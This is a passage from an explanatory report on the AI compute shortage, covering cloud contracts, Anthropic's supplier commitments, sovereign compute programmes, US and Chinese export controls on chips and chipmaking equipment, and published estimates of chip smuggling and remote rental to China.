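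Contract length is another barrier. CoreWeave extended its minimum from one year to three, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that contracts have also lengthened at Neysa, a Mumbai cloud company. About two years earlier most of its clients wanted six to twelve months, and now some sign for at least three years to protect themselves from shortages and rising prices. Customers renewing one-year H100 contracts in India pay 50 to 70 per cent more. But many venture capital firms refuse to fund long hardware commitments when models change so quickly, so a start-up with enough revenue to pay the monthly rent may still be unable to sign the only contract on offer.

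Cloud companies have good reasons for these terms. CoreWeave owed about $47 billion in the autumn of 2026. Its interest costs in the third quarter were $846 million, four times its operating income, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). It expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, which would reduce the amount it had to borrow. Lenders also want signed contracts before they finance new data centres. In CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator says that contracts come first and investment follows. A contract with a financially strong customer therefore helps such a company finance its next data centre, in addition to bringing in rent.

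Some capacity sits unused despite the shortage. Intrator said that CoreWeave could immediately sell everything it had to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back. Customers also hoard capacity. Exame cites a Cast AI report which found that 95 per cent of the GPU capacity reserved by thousands of organisations was idle, because they had bought more than they needed for fear of losing access later. Cast AI sells software that reduces this kind of waste, and its sample probably doesn't represent the big model developers. But if even a modest part of that capacity is idle, small buyers could get chips without waiting for new factories.

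Model developers pass the shortage on to their users. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026 GitHub capped the use of its coding assistant and Anthropic adjusted its session limits. Anthropic's API was available 98.95 per cent of the time over 90 days, or about 23 hours of downtime. The usual cloud standard of 99.99 per cent would allow 13 minutes. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free compute for other products. These companies were short of compute despite having some of the largest supply contracts in the world.

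### What Anthropic and Amazon gave each other

The largest buyers go beyond renting and commit to their suppliers for a decade. One example is Anthropic's contract with Amazon, whose terms became public when Anthropic prepared to sell shares on the stock market. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes those terms.

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract. The minimum averages $11 billion a year over ten years. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on all its compute in the first half of 2026, so the contract commits it to roughly 60 per cent of its current annual compute spending, even if demand for its models falls or another company's chips become cheaper.

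Amazon supplies Anthropic with capital as well as computers. It has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023, has an option to invest $20 billion more, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing. It will provide the financing in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. In return, Amazon gets a stake capped at 12 per cent, without votes, a board seat or the right to send an observer. Amazon has also dedicated a large campus, Rainier, to Anthropic's models, so it cannot rent those machines to the start-ups waiting for them.

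If Anthropic failed, Amazon could lose both its investment and its largest promised payments. Amazon would still own the data centres, and in a shortage it could rent them to another customer. The contract suits both companies while compute is scarce, but Anthropic bears most of the risk of a glut because it would have no similar fallback if the shortage ended early.

Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier's money goes out as investment and comes back as sales. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) describes a series of them, including OpenAI's deals with AMD and Nvidia, and reports comparisons with the dot-com bubble. The Amazon arrangement is only partly circular, because Amazon's $13 billion and the promised $15 billion come to about a quarter of the $110 billion. Customers and other investors have to supply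 the rest.

Anthropic has signed similar contracts with five other companies. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported the amounts below, which come from an early version of Anthropic's share prospectus that Reuters saw.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases; neither side can cancel except after a default |
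| Google | At least $111.1 billion | Until July 2033; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Until April 2036; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Until 2029; mostly cancellable at 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Until May 2033; Anthropic can cancel only after a serious breach |
| AMD | Over $20 billion expected | AMD also buys up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares |

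These add up to $518 billion. Anthropic has to pay about 80 per cent of it, everything in the table except xAI and AMD, even if it does not use the capacity. Other published totals are higher. MarketWatch arrived at up to $807 billion in October by adding firm commitments to spending that may never happen, and the public version of the filing blacks out the company's own total, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains.

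Spreading purchases over six suppliers protects Anthropic if one of them fails or raises its prices. It does less about a conflict of interest that Anthropic lists as a risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing and sell its models to their customers, while developing rival models. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through these three companies. A supplier could slow a competitor down without breaking a contract, by delivering late or giving its own researchers the newest chips. None of the three is known to have done this to Anthropic, and each would lose a great deal of income if it did.

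Anthropic is also short of capacity despite the contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the company as saying that customers have consistently wanted more than it could serve, although it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Buyers without the means to plan that far ahead are in a much weaker position.

### Governments in the same queue

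Governments that want AI compute on their own territory mostly have to buy it from these suppliers. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to keep growing, partly because of national AI projects. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for the concentration of compute comes from the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in April 2026. According to the index, all countries other than the United States and China together have about a tenth of the compute.

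Some Gulf states have tried to get chips sooner by offering American companies land, money and electricity. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At two kilowatts per accelerator, 200 megawatts is enough for about 100,000 chips. G42 was to build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it, so the two American companies could cut off its users. The US government could also stop further chip deliveries by refusing export licences. The UAE could turn off the cluster's power, but it would not gain any computing capacity by doing so.

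The European Union chose public investment. In 2025, the European Commission said it would raise €20 billion for four or five "AI gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It had not selected any sites by the end of that year. European operators would control who could use the machines from day to day, giving Europe more control than renting from an American cloud would. The chips would still come from American designers, so the United States could block replacements and upgrades. Five such centres would hold only about half a million chips, while Observer reports that Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google alone covered up to a million TPUs.

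India's programme started smaller and reached users sooner. By late 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission offered start-ups and researchers a pool of about 38,000 GPUs at an average of roughly ₹65 an hour. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the state pays part of the rent. Mint puts the usual commercial rate for an H100 on demand at ₹379 to ₹596 an hour. The pool's average includes weaker chips, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but the discount is clearly large. The government decides who receives it, but the cloud companies can choose whether to offer their chips again when their agreements with the state expire, and rising commercial rents give them a reason to ask for more money or leave.

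The United States also wants to choose which foreign buyers it helps. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of American companies offer other countries a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and security, with government help on financing. A country that accepts may get its chips sooner than it could alone, but it also becomes dependent on one group of suppliers under one government for every part of the package. The programme sets aside no chips and was still being set up at the end of 2025.

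None of these arrangements gives a country full control, which may be the wrong goal for most governments. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking which layers a state controls, and at what cost. They think most states can control where models run, who uses them and what happens to the data, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The hardware requirements support this, since a few thousand chips could run K3 for many hospitals and ministries but could not train a frontier model.

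### Moving chips between buyers

Pooled purchasing, public compute and priority for domestic buyers are all meant to help customers whom suppliers turn away. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 accelerators available this year and its customers want 15,000. Changing the rule for sharing them out changes which customers go without, but demand for 5,000 accelerators will go unmet under any rule.

Pooled purchasing gets small buyers past the minimum order. The venture capital firm General Catalyst was considering it for the start-ups it invests in, according to Exame. Fifty start-ups that each need twenty chips can together rent 1,000 for a year, and one experienced negotiator can probably get them better terms. Those chips then go to them instead of to other buyers. The pool also needs a member or sponsor willing to pay if some of the start-ups close during the year, which is the risk the cloud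 company wanted to avoid. If the start-ups share their chips instead of each keeping a reserve, fewer chips sit idle.

Governments can buy or rent accelerators for researchers and have a committee award time on them by scientific merit, so a good project can go ahead without a rich sponsor. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, works this way. In a shortage, though, the government's order makes some other buyer wait longer. The country gains if that buyer is a company that would have left the chips idle, but if it is the health authority, one public service has displaced another. A government can reduce the damage by ordering before the makers have fixed their capacity for the delivery year, when a firm order may persuade them to build slightly more.

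Giving domestic buyers priority is the bluntest of these measures. The GAIN AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have made chipmakers offer advanced accelerators to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December, after Nvidia had lobbied against it.

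In the example, a rule like this would matter only if some of the 10,000 chips were about to go abroad. If 2,000 were, American buyers could claim them ahead of foreign buyers. But a right to buy first is most useful to customers who can order immediately and pay a deposit, so the large cloud companies would probably take most of them. An American university that could not meet the minimum order before the law passed still could not meet it. To help the university, Congress would have to reserve some chips for small buyers or force suppliers to accept small orders.

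Priority can increase the number of accelerators only by taking capacity away from other products. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, if there were enough memory and packaging for them. Phone buyers would be worse off. TSMC was already moving wafers from phones to AI chips because AI customers were worth more to it, so a government order to do the same would add little.

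## How do export rules decide who may buy or rent advanced chips?

A buyer who has paid a deposit and has a place in the queue may still need a government's permission. For accelerators, that usually means the US government, because its export rules cover nearly every advanced AI chip, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. It mostly controlled where chips went and who received them until November 2026, when it extended the controls to companies that rent chips abroad without receiving them.

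### The parts of a chip control

Whether a sale needs a licence depends first on the item. BIS lists controlled goods and gives each a code. Fast accelerators have the code 3A090, and servers that contain them have 4A090.

The rules also depend on the destination country, and BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that the US government considers a national security or missile technology concern, and A:5 contains close US partners.

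Since November 2023, a buyer can also need a licence because its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country (a "barred company" from here on, although BIS can still grant it a licence). For example, a Frankfurt office whose ultimate parent is in Beijing counts as Chinese for this purpose. BIS also controls some uses of chips, such as certain supercomputers, wherever they take place.

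US export rules can apply to chips that never enter the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains the foreign direct product rule, under which the US controls even an item made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if American technology, design software or machinery produced it. Almost every advanced chip plant depends on such software and machinery. US rules therefore cover an Nvidia chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre, as well as many chips that foreign companies design.

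### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS measures an accelerator's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

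1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the H100 is half as fast as at 8 bits, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but BIS does not count this speedup.

With a limit on TPP alone, a designer could split a large chip into several small ones and join them together again in the server. BIS therefore also uses performance density:

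Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

The area used to calculate density includes only silicon made with modern manufacturing processes, roughly the 16-nanometre generation and later. The H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. A chip equal to a quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only 3,958 but the same density, so it would still need a licence.

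| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip falls into a category if it meets the criteria in either of that category's rows. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall into neither category if they are not designed or marketed for data centres, which exempts most gaming hardware. The November 2026 rule left these limits unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

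### From the first chip rule to the Diffusion Rule

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. The US government had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan as now wanting "as large of a lead as possible". The rule covered chips that combined a high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia kept the processing speed and slowed the connections. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which were somewhat worse than the originals but not much slower.

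A year later BIS closed that route in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, so slowing a chip's connections no longer helped it avoid the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips reaching China through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

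In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) bound for barred destinations. The controls apply to the South Korean makers through the foreign direct product rule. They deny Huawei and other Chinese accelerator designers access to HBM, which creates scarcity for those designers' customers because Huawei cannot build as many accelerators as the customers want. HBM already inside a finished accelerator falls under the accelerator's own rules, so Nvidia could still sell it to China as part of a permitted chip.

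The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first attempt to ration accelerators across the whole world. It had three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access |
|---|---|---|
| First | The US and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted for companies based there |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland | A national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025–2027, about 50,000 H100s |
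| Third | Macau and group D:5 | Effectively none |

The text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required first-tier buyers to certify that, without BIS's approval, they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the tier or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced closed models. A second-tier buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without drawing on the national cap. Data-centre operators that met security standards could apply for much larger allowances. The rule also controlled the export of some closed models' weights.

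The rule's quota would have denied a Polish university access to chips, even though nobody suspected the university of working for China. Supporters thought this worthwhile because the rule would keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, where Washington could monitor them. Opponents, including Nvidia, expected the excluded countries to turn to Chinese suppliers. Neither prediction was tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it.

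The earlier controls stayed in force. The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement from one section of the regulations to another, so companies asked whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed in 2026 that the requirement still applied.

### H20 and H200 sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9, below the table's thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. But its memory delivers about 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's 3.35. TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, so the H20 is better at running models than you would expect from its TPP.

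In April 2025, BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter without changing the published limits. Nvidia reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

The Trump administration then changed its mind, telling Nvidia in July that it would grant licences and asking in August for 15 per cent of the revenue in return. But Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter to July and only about $50 million of H20 sales in the next quarter, by which time Beijing was discouraging purchases.

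In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, this time for 25 per cent. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS said it would consider licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

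The exporter has to check its Chinese customers and have the chips tested in the United States. The volume shipped to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers. The exporter must also show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, so a shortage in the United States is a reason to refuse an export licence. Testing also brings Taiwanese-made chips into the United States, where the government can collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff.

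BIS justified the change by citing the security benefits of American leadership in artificial intelligence. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and help pay for its research. Opponents reply that an H200 trains Chinese models as well as it trains American ones. Both arguments assume that the chips reach China. In February 2026, Nvidia's finance chief said that the US government had approved small amounts, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in.

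### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Companies barred from buying the best chips seemed free to rent them in a third country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

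BIS reversed this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November. (Its text uses "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, following an executive order.) A supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the operator gives, or will give, a barred company access to a "significant volume" of compute. National Law Review (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP:

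12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is about 330 chips for B200s. That is plenty for a company that only wants to run models, since Kimi K3 fits on twenty H100s, and it leaves room for some training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s except for their connections. The same run would take a little over five months on 750 of those chips. The limit therefore allows a training run of that size, though slowly, but rules out runs on tens of thousands of chips.

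The limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centres as separate sites that operate as a single pool. A cloud company that rents a barred customer 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Sweden as one cluster needs a licence, because the chips total 12.7 million TPP.

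It is less clear whether the limit applies to each barred company separately or to all of an operator's barred customers combined. BIS's explanation refers to "an entity", which suggests that the limit applies to each company. In that case, one large site could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H100s each. The law firms' summaries use both the singular and the plural, and an operator would be unwise to rely on the lenient reading before BIS confirms it.

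Staying below 12 million TPP does not always avoid a licence requirement either. Holland & Knight reports that, in BIS's view, the 2023 headquarters control has always covered chips for any data centre where a barred company remotely uses more than half the capacity. By that reading, a Chinese company that rents 60 of a small site's 100 chips creates a licence requirement at less than a tenth of the new limit. BIS has told companies that read the rule differently to report their own violations, though many of them had a reasonable excuse, given BIS's earlier advice on cloud services.

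Suppliers must find out who will use the chips by obtaining records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The checks extend to customers' customers, so a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners is still covered if it rents the chips to train a model for a company in Shanghai.

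The duty continues after delivery. If an operator installs chips for European customers and later rents a large block of them to a barred company, the operator itself needs BIS's permission. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. Putting the chip into a foreign-made server does not remove the need for permission, because the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not cover suppliers who know of a forbidden use.

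An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest items in an online shop. The operator must file a report with BIS to use the exception, and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that it excludes systems that incorporate generative models. A Chinese social media company can therefore use rented chips above the limit to rank videos, but not to run a chatbot.

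Data centres that already served barred companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and having applied by then isn't enough. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists three questions that BIS has left open: what happens to operators that have applied but have no licence by that date, which factors will decide the applications, and how the exception for recommender systems will work. The operators' Chinese customers risk losing access to chips that are already installed and running.

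The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. Congress had been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over rented compute, and WilmerHale takes BIS's support for it as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. The control on new shipments is easier to defend than the claim over a foreign operator's later rental contracts, because BIS has long restricted exports by their intended use. But the legal argument probably matters less than BIS's threat to restrict future exports to operators that carry on without a licence, since even an operator that wins in court still needs replacement chips.

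The rule may still change, since BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027. The White House was closely involved. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Five more countries and the case of the UAE

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers them likely transit points for illegal resale. This brings the number of countries on the list to about 45. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided the exporter files a monthly report listing the parties, products, quantities and TPP. BIS can add more countries. It has also threatened to impose import restrictions and a lower status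 in the export rules on governments that tolerate evasion.

If the health authority that wanted twenty H100s were in Malaysia, its supplier would now have to apply for a licence. The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders would have let it import far more than twenty without one, but BIS has formally repealed the rule. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur needs no destination licence for the same chips, so the authority may find it quicker to rent from that company, even if it wanted its own machines to keep patient records under local control. Washington can also see from the monthly reports where the chips are. Farrell and Newman call this kind of surveillance power the panopticon effect.

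Advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates already required a licence before the November rule. The July 2026 rule "maintains license requirements" for these chips, with exemptions for government agencies, approved local companies and certain American AI companies (Federal Register, 2026). BIS's summary of the November rule also does not include the UAE among the added countries. Holland & Knight is therefore wrong to call the requirement new, while *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, a Legal 500 article, correctly says that the November rule preserves earlier treatment.

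The confusion probably comes from the Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the rule, but it had replaced the old country requirements in the text of the regulations, so BIS had to restore them when it repealed the rule. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* shows that the July text named the UAE only in the clause on 3A090.b chips and related items, and that BIS explained separately that the same terms applied to other advanced chips.

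BIS presumes it will approve licences for companies without an exemption. G42, which is building the Stargate UAE cluster, and its cloud company Core42 have a 270-day exemption that expires on 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). After that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Even an exempt company needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a barred customer.

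The rules together give these results for different buyers of 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP:

| Buyer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt office of a Beijing company | Yes, because of its headquarters |
| Malaysian cloud company | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysian branch of an American cloud company | No, with monthly reports |
| The same branch, renting all 1,000 to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the use |
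| Norwegian cloud company with only European customers | No |
| UAE company without an exemption | Yes, with approval likely |

### Chip designers and their factories

A barred company could also design its own accelerator and have a foreign factory make it. In 2024, TSMC discovered that processors it had made had ended up in Huawei's accelerators. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* put the burden of proof on factories and packaging firms. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, BIS presumes any logic chip from the 16/14-nanometre generation or later to be a restricted data-centre chip until someone shows otherwise.

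A factory could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer or the designer met the criteria to be "authorised". It could also rely on a certificate that the finished chip had, for example, fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule removes the certificate option for designers with a location or ultimate parent in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or the five added countries. Factories and packaging firms also need a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

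This affects companies that the rules were not aimed at. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption. An Israeli start-up without this approval may pay for its wafers, reach the front of TSMC's queue and still be unable to collect its chips.

### Dutch, Japanese and American controls on chipmaking equipment

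A country that makes its own accelerators doesn't need a licence to buy them, so the United States and its allies also restrict the machines used to make them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which use a longer wavelength of light but can print fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin films and etching them. Japanese firms lead in several of these steps.

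American rules cover Applied Materials, Lam Research and other US toolmakers. Since October 2022, the rules have also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls over foreign-made equipment. According to Mondaq's article on the HBM rules, a single American-origin chip can bring a foreign-made machine under American control, and BIS presumes that all such machines contain one. The rule exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which run their own controls.

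Dutch export licences help keep other governments' controls effective. If ASML were free to sell, stricter American rules would mainly reduce American toolmakers' sales, and Chinese factories would still get their lithography machines. Each government's controls therefore depend on the others keeping theirs. Denying machines to a Chinese factory leaves its customers short of chips. Permission to buy one machine wouldn't end the shortage quickly, because the factory would still have to install it and learn to use it.

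### China's own controls

China controls most of the world's refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets, lasers and polishing materials that chipmaking machines need. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. In October it announced a much broader system, modelled partly on the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would need Chinese permission to re-export products in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. China would decide case by case on applications for use in chips of 14 nanometres or finer.

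Through these licences, Beijing can deny access to equipment makers and their suppliers. A factory with a few months of stock can keep running while it waits, so the damage appears late. Beijing gains more from threatening a refusal than from carrying it out, because a long refusal would also hurt Chinese buyers. If it outlasted the stocks, ASML and others would build fewer machines, and chips would become scarce for everyone a year or two later.

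The threat won a concession from the United States, which suspended a new rule after Trump and Xi Jinping met in October 2025. The rule would have extended US restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. China suspended the October controls for a year in return. The US suspension was set to run until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) and China's until the next day, though either government could extend its own. The April licence requirement stayed in place.

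China has also discouraged its own companies from buying American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. According to press reports, officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September told the largest ones to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. They reportedly later required new data centres with state funding to use domestic accelerators. In January 2026 customs officers reportedly had orders to block H200s, but later that month Beijing reportedly approved some purchases by large internet companies.

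A company such as Alibaba needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to install H200s in China. The Chinese government has a reason to refuse chips its companies want, because every H200 order is one that Huawei does not get, and the US government can stop the next delivery by letter, as it did with the H20. In the short term, refusal leaves Chinese developers with less compute while domestic production catches up.

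## How do barred buyers still reach advanced chips, and what can stop it?

Chinese companies use many advanced American chips that they could not legally import. Middlemen divert some of these chips by buying them for a permitted country and then sending them to China. Others stay abroad, and Chinese companies rent them over the internet from data centres in places such as Malaysia. Diversion has been illegal since the controls began, but most rental was lawful until November 2026.

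### Why the law treated diversion and rental differently

A licence requirement stays with a chip after its first sale. If a Singaporean company buys a server for use in Malaysia and then sends it to Shenzhen, that shipment needs an American licence, no matter how many firms have owned the server.

In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. According to the indictment, a company bought far more servers than it could house, and brokers sent most of them to China. The indictment gives a figure for only some of these shipments, $510 million worth of servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026).

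Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud. Its prosecutors have charged five people and six companies in one case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The latest charges concern 917 servers that two companies bought between May 2024 and February 2025. The companies allegedly had reason to believe that the seller had obtained the servers through crime. Purchases by Chinese universities are another likely channel, according to *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS. The study is based partly on Chinese government records.

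Barred buyers can use advanced chips without importing them by renting servers abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The export rules did not stop them from taking the model's weights home.

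In August 2026, BIS was still working out how much of this renting went on, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). BIS has since said that its 2023 rules already covered some of it.

### How much compute each route supplies

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The estimate's 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chips are converted to H100-equivalents by dividing their speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as a little over two.

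The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the detection rate. If 200,000 detected H100-equivalents had reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent, and Epoch AI considers both rates possible. Its median detection rate of 25 per cent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This calculation gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

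The other calculation starts with vendors in China. It multiplies their number (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass them. The median is 700,000 chips. The agreement between the two calculations is only weak support for either, because their ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway, and some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence.

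Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being diverted to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling advanced chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from customs. But customs offices often record where a product was made rather than the last country it passed through, so legitimate sales through a third country could explain part of the gap.

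Rented chips are even harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is based on the compute left over after American laboratories have rented theirs, so it is the most Chinese companies could rent. The lower figure relies on reported deals and is probably closer to the truth.

The most widely quoted forecast comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to the institute's forecast as reported in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The Russian site ServerNews reports that the institute expects rental to supply 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents (22 per cent) in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million (32 per cent) in 2027.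 The totals include Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The institute was calling for tighter limits on rental when it published these numbers, so its 2027 forecast presumably assumes no such limits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports the institute's estimates of current shares as 24 per cent for rental and 22 per cent for smuggling.

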